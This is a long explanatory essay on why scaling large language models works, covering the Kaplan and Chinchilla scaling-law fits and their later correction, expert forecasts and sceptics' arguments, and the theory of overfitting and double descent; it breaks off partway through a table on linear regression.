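# Why scaling large language models works: the failed predictions, the dynamics of training, and what interpretability has to explain

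## What a scaling law says

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers make the network larger, train it on more text and use more computation for the training. The formula for this curve is called a neural scaling law. Since about 2020, the laboratories that build these models have relied on the curve, which they can estimate beforehand from much smaller networks. Researchers fitted the formula to the results of training runs and did not derive it from a theory. Many of them had expected large networks to perform poorly, and why the curve has this shape remains an open question.

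### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that made scaling laws prominent, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nobody has to label the training text, because the token that actually came next is the right answer.

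The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in seven, as a geometric average. No model can bring the loss to zero, since several continuations of a sentence are often equally reasonable, and the part that no model can remove is the irreducible loss. The remainder is the reducible loss.

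The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters, or weights. Training starts from random values and changes them by gradient descent. At each step the network processes a batch of text, the training program computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and it moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Engineers usually raise it briefly at the start and then lower it over the rest of the run, on a schedule they fix in advance. A standard run in Kaplan's study had 250,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 130 billion tokens in all.

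### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix to get a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

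Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to get a score for each. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Each layer has several such units, called heads, which run in parallel. The feed-forward part handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that typically makes it four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to its original length.

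The softmax function converts the scores to weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At the output, a last matrix turns the residual stream into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the same function turns the logits into probabilities.

A layer of width d with the usual proportions has about 12d² parameters, 4d² in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward network. Loss depends little on how the parameters are arranged. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters. A scaling law can therefore use the parameter count N and ignore the shape. Training takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and about four more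 to compute the gradients, so training N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations.

### The formula and one worked example

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described their final losses with one equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

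E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with unlimited text and perfect training. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample of D tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast the two terms shrink as N and D grow, and the coefficients A and B set how large they are at a given scale. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling N reduces A/N^α by about 21%, and doubling D reduces B/D^β by about 18%. Halving A/N^α requires nearly eight times as many parameters.

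Plots of scaling laws usually have logarithmic axes. If text is unlimited, the reducible loss is just the size term, A/N^α, and its logarithm is log A − α log N, a straight line with slope −α. The total loss also includes the floor E, so its logarithm, log(E + A/N^α), is a curve that flattens towards log E. Over a narrow range of sizes that curve can look straight, which has caused a good deal of confusion.

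Hoffmann's group tested its results by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.08, and its data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.16. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. On this fit, the floor, which reflects the unpredictability of text, is by far the largest part of the loss.

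### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Power laws in learning are older than language models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) traces them to work by Cortes and colleagues in 1993. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey, includes a 2001 study in which Banko and Brill found that error on a word-disambiguation task fell as a power of the amount of training data. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported straight lines on log-log plots for images, speech and language. Their networks had under 100 million parameters and their results covered two or three orders of magnitude, according to the unsigned summary in Papernotes' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

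Kaplan's group extended the range to eight orders of magnitude in computation, by its own count. It fitted pure power laws with no floor. Loss is proportional to N^−0.076 when only the number of parameters, N, limits the model, and to D^−0.095 when only the amount of data, D, does. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the entire loss by 0.95 in the first case. The group wrote that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. A follow-up by many of the same people separated reducible from irreducible loss, as *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* recounts.

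People acted on the advice about computing budgets. Weng's *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, a survey from June 2026, treats scaling laws as essentially a way to divide computation between N and D. The two studies disagreed on that division. For a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan's results called for a network 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text, even though the data exponent is the larger of the two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points to the explanation that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they reach a given loss after fewer tokens. Developers therefore built very large networks and kept the text at roughly 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, and another model 530 billion.

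Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the computation. To test this at full scale, they trained Chinchilla with the same computation as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every subset of a large collection of test texts. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. These are only two large runs, as the paper acknowledges, and Chinchilla also had a slightly better optimiser, but Kaplan's rule would have favoured the larger model.

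Hoffmann's group gave two reasons for the disagreement. First, Kaplan's runs all used the same learning-rate schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and the analysis used losses from partway through, when the learning rate was still high. A run with a schedule fitted to the shorter length would have reached a lower loss. Training on less text therefore looked less effective than it was, which contributed to the conclusion that extra computation should go mainly into model size. Second, many of Kaplan's networks had under 100 million parameters. The best allocation shifts somewhat as models grow, so a line fitted to small models gives the wrong allocation for large ones.

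Later work added another cause, which may be the most important one: the two studies counted parameters differently. Kaplan's group left the embedding matrix out of the parameter count N, because the results for networks of different depth then fell on a single line. In a tiny network, that matrix is most of the model. A transformer with two layers of width 128 has about 6.4 million parameters in the embedding and 0.4 million elsewhere. A network with 48 layers of width 1,600 is about 230 times larger if the embedding is counted and about 3,750 times larger if it isn't. The optimal size therefore seems to rise much more steeply with computation when the embedding is left out. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers, counted the parameters both ways, and found that this choice reproduced the discrepancy between the two studies, in line with two papers from 2024. Their result does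 not rule out the effect of the schedule, which Hoffmann's group demonstrated separately.

### What the refits changed

The Chinchilla paper estimated the best allocation in three ways. The fitted equation gave about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated the discrepancy. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper, reading the model size and computation from the position of each dot and the loss from its colour. Their fit to these points gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

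Two mistakes caused the difference. First, the original paper averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before finding the best values. One of its authors later confirmed this. Second, the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also explains why the reported error bars were far too narrow. Justifying them would have required around 600,000 training runs.

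The table compares what the two sets of numbers give for Chinchilla and for Gopher.

| Fit | Model | Floor E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Gopher | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
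| Besiroglu and colleagues | Gopher | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |

Both fits put Chinchilla ahead, but they differ on whether it was the best model for the computation used. Making the network 1% larger and cutting the text by 1% keeps the computation the same, but shrinks the size term by α percent and increases the data term by β percent. At the best allocation the two changes cancel, so α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the published values give 0.028 and 0.046 for these two products, which would favour a smaller network with more text. The refitted values give 0.028 for both, so Chinchilla's allocation was close to the best and the published equation was inaccurate.

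Twenty tokens per parameter only gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation. A company that will run its model for millions of users also cares about the cost of running it, which favours a smaller network trained for much longer. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

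### How a good fit misleads

The most common error is to leave out the floor. On a log-log plot, the steepness of the total loss is α multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, and that share shrinks as models improve. With Chinchilla's published values and unlimited text, the slope is about 0.12 at 70 million parameters and under 0.02 at 70 billion, although α is 0.34 throughout. A straight line fitted to the total loss therefore gives an exponent that is too small and that depends on where the line starts. Barkeshli and colleagues found that this can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. This error probably explains a good part of the gap between Kaplan's 0.076 and Chinchilla's 0.34, but the two studies also used different text and counted parameters differently, so their exponents are not strictly comparable.

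The quality of the fit also depends on the equation. Barkeshli's group obtained better fits by treating size and data separately, with a new floor and exponent for each fixed value of the other, and it doubts that the combined Chinchilla formula has much theoretical support. Power laws still did well in its tests of loss against data, with a mean squared error 50 to 100 times lower than that of exponential curves. *(Mis)Fitting* covers more than 50 papers on scaling trends, of which 45 fitted power laws, and most left out details needed to reproduce the result. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* reports that changing only the random starting weights can move the loss by up to 4%, which is more than the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher in the table.

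Extrapolation magnifies small discrepancies. Hoffmann's three methods estimate the right amount of text for a network of one billion parameters at 20, 20 and 27 billion tokens. For a network of ten trillion parameters, they give 216, 292 and 1,426 trillion tokens. Much of that spread comes from the fitting mistake described above, but the close estimates for the smaller network gave little sign of it. The method that held up fixes the computation, varies the size of the network, and fits a parabola to the losses to find the lowest point. *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* reports that these fits also introduce errors into the projections.

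The formula also works only within a limited range. For a network of 1,000 parameters, it predicts a loss of about 40, while random guessing gives about 11. Hoffmann's group fitted it to runs that made less than one full pass through the data, so it can't be relied on to predict what happens when a developer runs out of text and starts to repeat it. Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* notes that, in deep learning in general, breaks in a trend are hard to foresee from small models.

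Extrapolation can still succeed. The blog survey *Scaling Law* (2025) recounts that OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4 by fitting a curve with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. But OpenAI trained those models by the same method as GPT-4, and it had to train GPT-4 to find out whether the forecast was right. A good fit to the small models could not have established that.

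### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that "scaling works" may mean that loss falls predictably, that useful abilities come with lower loss, or that neither trend has stopped at any scale tried so far. The evidence for these three claims varies widely in quality.

The claim that loss is predictable has the best support, but it is narrower than it sounds. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, notes that the law relates the number of parameters to the loss on held-out text from a fixed distribution. The numbers change if the data, tokenizer or training recipe changes. The law is also only a description, and Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, that a scaling law can summarise behaviour without supplying a complete causal mechanism.

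A scaling law has no term for abilities, so whether they improve as loss falls is a separate question. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU, but it did worse in four of the 57 subjects and no better in two more. Models with limited abilities can also follow a clean power law. Barkeshli's group reproduced the essential scaling results for language using two-layer transformers with a context of only 100 tokens, which are far less capable than GPT-4.

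The trends have not stopped so far, which is compatible with steeply diminishing returns. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) sets out to explain why progress has stayed economically meaningful despite them. Training Chinchilla with ten times the parameters and ten times the text, for example, would take a hundred times the computation. The published formula predicts that this would lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, and the refit predicts a drop from 1.97 to 1.89. The two formulas also give different estimates of the floor, the loss that no amount of scaling could get below. Chinchilla is about 0.25 nats above it on the published numbers and about 0.16 on the refit. The floor is itself an extrapolation, and no one has trained a model that comes close enough to check it.

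## What experts predicted about scaling, and what happened

How surprising the success of scaling was depends on what people expected to go wrong. A sceptic could predict that the loss would stop falling as networks grew, that it would fall without bringing useful abilities, or that the abilities would come much later than they did. Very few people predicted in writing that the loss would level off. The best-known sceptics doubted that predicting text could produce understanding or reasoning. The numerical predictions that were most clearly wrong were about timing.

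### The people who expected it

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019. He reviewed decades of work on chess, Go, speech and vision, and argued that general methods able to use more computation had ended up far ahead of methods built on human expertise. He included no scaling curves and no dates for future advances. Hestness's group at Baidu and Kaplan's team at OpenAI did publish scaling curves, but these described only loss, not what a model with a given loss could do.

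Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, tried to supply that link in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they only need to train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will then appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. In the weak form, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, intelligence needs many separate algorithms that will improve with scale but that researchers must still invent one by one.

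Branwen describes a model learning to predict English one character at a time. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers the loss to about 5 bits, learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together lowers it to a little under 3. At about 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense, and after that every gain is tiny. For example, always picking the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. People's loss on the same task is about 0.7 bits. Branwen argued that the remaining gap between a good model and a person must come from things like causality, common sense and other people's intentions, since the model has already learned everything easier. To predict as well as a person, it would have to learn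 those too.

He called this argument logically impeccable but admitted that it had never convinced him. He had thought that training might take more text than exists, or that networks of any practical size might use up their capacity on facts and style. Although he was an enthusiast, he had also thought that the scaling curves were already starting to bend and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. This is one of the few recorded doubts about the loss itself. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, changed his mind.

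Branwen knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction that GPT-3's abilities would appear at that size. His own loss figures contain a mistake. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second comes from a formula in nats. GPT-2's loss is about 2.3 nats, so the drop was closer to a quarter. He also extrapolated the formula, which has no floor, to a model with a thousand times the computation and got 1.24. That is well below the floors of 1.69 and 1.82 in the two Chinchilla fits, though the comparison is rough because those fits used different text.

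### How researchers received GPT-3

GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, and it could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Accounts of the reaction conflict. Branwen wrote at the time that researchers showed remarkably little interest and that most public comment was dismissive. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he summed up the consensus with the title of a blog post, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". But Quanta Magazine (2025), which interviewed 19 current and former natural language processing researchers, reports that many of them saw GPT-3 as the moment everything changed. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on his students' dissertation topics and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Christopher Potts of Stanford tried to show his group, with a few logic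 questions, that the model was a party trick, but he gave up after several attempts.

Access to the model explains part of the difference. Callison-Burch and Potts had used it, while most readers of the paper had only its benchmark scores, and Branwen remarked that those scores would not have led anyone to expect the samples. The phrase "disappointing paper" came from the blogger nostalgebraist, who later explained that he had meant the paper, not the model. Neither Branwen's account nor the one in Quanta is neutral. Branwen was arguing a case and has since edited his essay, and the researchers in Quanta were speaking five years later, after ChatGPT had come out.

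*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 people in May and June 2022 who had each published at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with any resources that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in NLP. The respondents had guessed that 47% would agree, the widest gap between guess and result in the survey. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, and 72% said that the field focused too much on scale.

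The survey's sample covers about 5% of the people who qualified, and it overrepresents Americans and probably Twitter users. The statement about scaling is also very strong, so someone could reject it and still expect rapid progress. Of the same respondents, 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence. The survey therefore shows that most of the field doubted that scale would be enough, but not that they expected it to fail.

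### The case against

Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is decades older than large language models. Children hear a limited and messy sample of sentences and are rarely corrected, yet they settle on rules of grammar that the sample does not determine. Chomsky concluded that they must be born with strong constraints on what a language can be. On this view, nothing would lead a network without such constraints to the right rules. Even if it did well, we would learn little about people from it, because it should have no more trouble learning a language that no human could learn than learning a human one.

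In a 2020 argument about meaning, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that intercepts messages between people and learns to reproduce the patterns in them. They argued that however fluent the octopus became, it would never understand life on land, because it had only encountered the form of language. Bender's later paper with Timnit Gebru and others, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", is often cited alongside this argument, but according to Quanta Magazine, it grew out of a different question, which Gebru had asked Bender, about the possible downsides of making language models ever bigger.

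Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. He argued that the scaling curves measured how well a model predicts words rather than comprehension, which was what mattered. He also argued that the curves were only observations and might stop holding. He expected that neural networks would have to be combined with symbolic methods. *Against LLM reductionism* quotes a similar passage in which he says that bigger models are better at matching patterns but still don't have "genuine comprehension" and are very easy to break.

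Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays right is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. The writer janus had used the same arithmetic in 2021, in a comment on an essay by nostalgebraist, to argue for optimism. A model that is 90% accurate on each token almost never gets through 100 tokens without a mistake. At 99% accuracy it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. A modest improvement per token can therefore turn a useless system into a useful one. Both arguments assume that the model cannot correct its mistakes.

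The most careful sceptical case from this period is the essay that janus was answering, nostalgebraist (2021), *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*. Nostalgebraist agreed with the enthusiasts on most points. He accepted that loss would keep falling with more data and computation, that it might fall all the way to the irreducible part, and that a model that got there would have a large share of all human abilities. But he doubted that any affordable increase in scale would make models noticeably smarter, because the abilities people cared about might emerge only with the last small reduction in loss, too far away to matter.

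He also thought people had misread the evidence from GPT-3. A larger model that does better on a prompted test may be better at the task, or only better at working out which task the prompt specifies. Experiments by janus on translation supported the second explanation, because when the model failed without examples, its output was often not even an attempt at translation. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. These results led nostalgebraist to predict that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language, but their abstract reasoning would achieve little.

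He wrote the draft in July 2021 and published it that November with notes saying that he no longer fully endorsed it. He withdrew the claim that nobody knew what GPT-3 could really do, because a paper from March 2021 had described a better way to test such models. However, he knew of no results for models as large as GPT-3. He had also written that abilities almost never appear suddenly, but he now cited early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, where two of the four examples presented improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. He kept his view of abstract reasoning and said that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had not changed it much.

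### Forecasts with numbers

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each question. Two of the questions were about MMLU, the set of exam questions described earlier, and MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions that his group had released. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The group had written that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms, "rather than just scale".

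*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by the end of June 2022, and the actual result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the forecast distributions. Steinhardt had thought the MATH forecasts were too optimistic. He suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters, but he had no recorded predictions to check this against.

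The forecasters had some excuse, because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecast could be and the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group that faced no such limit on width, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast.

Scale was not the only cause of the jump. The record came from Google's Minerva, a very large language model with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote out its working and took a majority vote over many attempts. The use of these additional methods gives the MATH paper some support. The contest also included a test of how well image classifiers resist image changes designed to mislead them, and progress on that test was somewhat slower than forecast.

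Later forecasts were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results and finds that most of the forecasts were close.

| Test | Score when forecast | Median or combined forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics), June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions), June 2022 | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |
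| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs), 2025 | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), 2025 | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores for 2025 leave out OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified. A forecaster who knew about o3 had a much easier job than the table suggests.

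Surveys of experts cover a wider range of abilities, but their results are harder to score than forecasts on MATH because someone has to judge when a system has passed each milestone. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 and again in 2022 when AI would reach various milestones. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI forecasting, reviewed both surveys in 2023. It judged the 2016 answers reasonably well calibrated overall, with language and programming arriving earlier than expected and games and robotics later. The 2022 answers did worse. Respondents thought it would take years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert, but the blog judged that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months.

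Some forecasts for 2026 also went out of date quickly. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits its author's January predictions for the year. By early March, her forecast for the length of software task that AI could complete half the time already looked too conservative. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She came to think that it had, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

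### Was the surprise only hindsight?

If hardly any experts made numerical predictions that scaling would fail, people may have put together the story of their surprise afterwards. This objection is fair for the loss. There is no body of forecasts from before 2020 in which experts said the loss curve would flatten at a particular size, so nobody can count how many were wrong.

For abilities and timing, the objection is much weaker. The Hypermind forecasters made their predictions before the results came in, and they stood to win money for being right. Steinhardt said at the time that their MATH forecasts seemed too high, but they turned out to be far too low. Some researchers have also reviewed their own past statements. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) reread his talks from about 2018 to 2021 and concluded that he had been "clearly and obviously wrong". He had regarded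 language models as toys, even after GPT-3, and had thought that training on the next token could not produce text that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

Companies' actions are weaker evidence. Branwen noted in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, that no model besides GPT-3 had exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. He thought rival laboratories lacked conviction, but a training run of that size also takes money and months of engineering.

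Hindsight can also make people forget that they were surprised. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen complained that within six months researchers were claiming to have predicted GPT-3 all along. His own record, which he has marked publicly, is mixed. In 2022 he predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and he later called this his most important mistake. He also expected the largest vision models to become robust against deliberately misleading images, which his 2025 note lists as not yet proven. Enthusiasts could be too optimistic about what scale would fix, and the forecasters on Hypermind were also too optimistic about robustness.

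### What became of the sceptics' claims

The specific claims failed most clearly. Language models do produce coherent text well beyond a few paragraphs. They also learn grammar without built-in linguistic rules, and even nostalgebraist credited the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, with a true grasp of the regularity of syntax. This is evidence against the idea that a general learner could not acquire grammar from text, but it does not refute Chomsky's claim about children, who learn from far fewer words. By common estimates, a child hears at most about 100 million words before adolescence, while Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens.

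Another common claim was that a model that imitates people can't outperform them. Carlini cites chess research in which language models trained only on games by weaker players learned to play at a higher level than any game in their training data.

Judging by the FrontierMath results, the prediction that language models would manage little abstract reasoning has also failed. It is less clear how much of this progress came from scaling. Carlini wrote in March 2025 that GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, and that spending ten times as much might from then on bring only small improvements. But he also described another source of progress. DeepSeek made its r1 model by having an existing language model attempt hard problems and training it towards whatever had produced correct answers. Sceptics who said in 2021 that larger models would not reason were wrong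 about what language models would come to do, but those who said that predicting the next token would not be enough, even with unlimited scale, may still be right, because the leading laboratories stopped relying on it alone.

The sceptics' strongest remaining argument is that models are unreliable. When nostalgebraist compared models of different sizes, he found that the larger ones went on for longer before making an absurd mistake, but their mistakes were just as absurd. He expected GPT-4 to have the same problem, less often. At the end of 2025, the best system still failed more than a quarter of the simple computer tasks in OSWorld, down from three-quarters a year earlier. The score supports the complaint that models are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the problem is permanent. LeCun's formula doesn't show this either, because a model that checks its work can recover from an error.

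Other claims were too vague to test. Marcus did not say which measurement would show that deep learning had hit its wall, or by when. Bender and Koller's octopus lacks understanding however well it answers, so no score could prove them wrong. In a survey by Michael and colleagues, 51% of respondents said that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, but the respondents had to decide for themselves what "understand" meant. The strong scaling hypothesis is also too vague, because it predicts ever more sophisticated behaviour from ever larger networks without specifying how much larger. Its supporters can always say that a disappointing model was too small.

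## Why huge networks were expected to overfit or get stuck, and why they do not

Learning theory had long given two reasons to expect very large networks to do badly on any task. First, a network with enough parameters to memorise its training examples would do so and then predict new examples badly, which is called overfitting. Second, gradient descent only moves downhill, so it might get stuck at a solution far worse than the best one. Both arguments are valid, but each has a premise that turned out to be false for the networks people train.

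### The argument from overfitting

A model generalises if it does about as well on new examples as on those in its training set. The case against huge networks starts with their capacity: a network with more parameters than training examples can fit any set of labels, right or wrong. Training pushes the error on those examples towards zero, so the network will fit their labels, including the noise that real labels contain. Fitting this noise was expected to distort the network's predictions for new examples.

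In 1992 Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat put this worry about neural networks in terms of bias and variance. Imagine collecting many training sets of the same size from the same source and training a model on each. At a given input x, the bias is the difference between the models' average prediction and the true value f(x). The variance is the average squared distance between a single model's prediction and that average. For squared error, the parts add up:

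expected error at x = (f(x) − E[f̂(x)])² + E[(f̂(x) − E[f̂(x)])²] + σ²

Here f̂ is the trained model, E is the average over training sets, and σ² is the variance of the label noise, which no model can predict. A straight line fitted to a curved trend has high bias because it misses the curve whatever the sample. A polynomial that passes through every point has low bias but high variance, since a slightly different sample would change it greatly. In the textbook picture, bias falls and variance rises as models grow, so test error is U-shaped and lowest at an intermediate model size.

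Theorems about capacity, which is roughly the ability of a class of models to fit arbitrary labels, seemed to support this picture. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that finite capacity guarantees that, with enough data, every model in the class will probably have a training error close to its error on new data. The guarantee holds for any source of data and is stronger when capacity is lower. Capacity isn't the same as the number of parameters, though. The functions sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, but infinite capacity.

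The theorem also does not imply that a model without the guarantee will fail, although statisticians intuitively expected it to. The guarantee has to cover every possible source of data, including the most awkward ones, so a class of models can lack it and still do well on photographs or English text.

### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the premises. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so that the labels had no relation to the photographs. Then they trained an image network with about 1.65 million parameters, or 33 for each photograph, using the same settings as for the true labels. It reached 100% accuracy on the random labels and about 10% on new photographs, the same as guessing. A larger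 network fitted 95% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

Ordinary training can therefore make large networks memorise noise. But when the same CIFAR10 network was trained on the true labels, it reached 100% training accuracy and classified 86% of new photographs correctly. Zhang's group had switched off all explicit regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, such as a penalty on large weights. With a weight penalty and random cropping, accuracy rose to 89%. These techniques mattered more on ImageNet, where removing them lowered accuracy from 78% to 60%, but that is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularisation helps, sometimes a great deal, but it can't be the main reason that networks generalise.

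In another set of runs, the group randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the wrong labels exactly and still learned from the correct ones, and their test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. The last premise, that a model which has fitted noise must predict badly, is therefore false. An explanation based only on the architecture or the training algorithm is also insufficient, since both were the same for true and random labels.

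A network trained on images with random labels still learns something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments and proofs showing that the weights line up with the main directions of variation in the images. This can help when the network later trains on real labels.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the textbook U-shaped curve of test error in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. As a model grows, its test error falls and then rises until the model is just large enough to fit every training example, a size known as the interpolation threshold. Beyond the threshold, the error falls again, sometimes to below the bottom of the U. They called this double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work on simple models from as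 early as 1989.

In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same shape in modern image networks and in transformers trained to translate. They also saw it within a single training run, as the number of passes over the data increased. Near the threshold, extra data could make a model worse. Fitting a larger training set takes a larger model, so adding examples can move the peak to a model size that was previously past it.

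Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose each input has p independent features with variance 1, and the true answer is a weighted sum of them, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The labels also contain noise of variance 1, and there are n = 100 training examples. With fewer features than examples, least squares gives a single best set of weights. With more features than examples, infinitely many sets fit the labels exactly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. The average variance due to label noise is

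p/(n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) if p > n + 1.

| Features | Squared bias | Variance from the choice of examples | Variance from label noise | Total |
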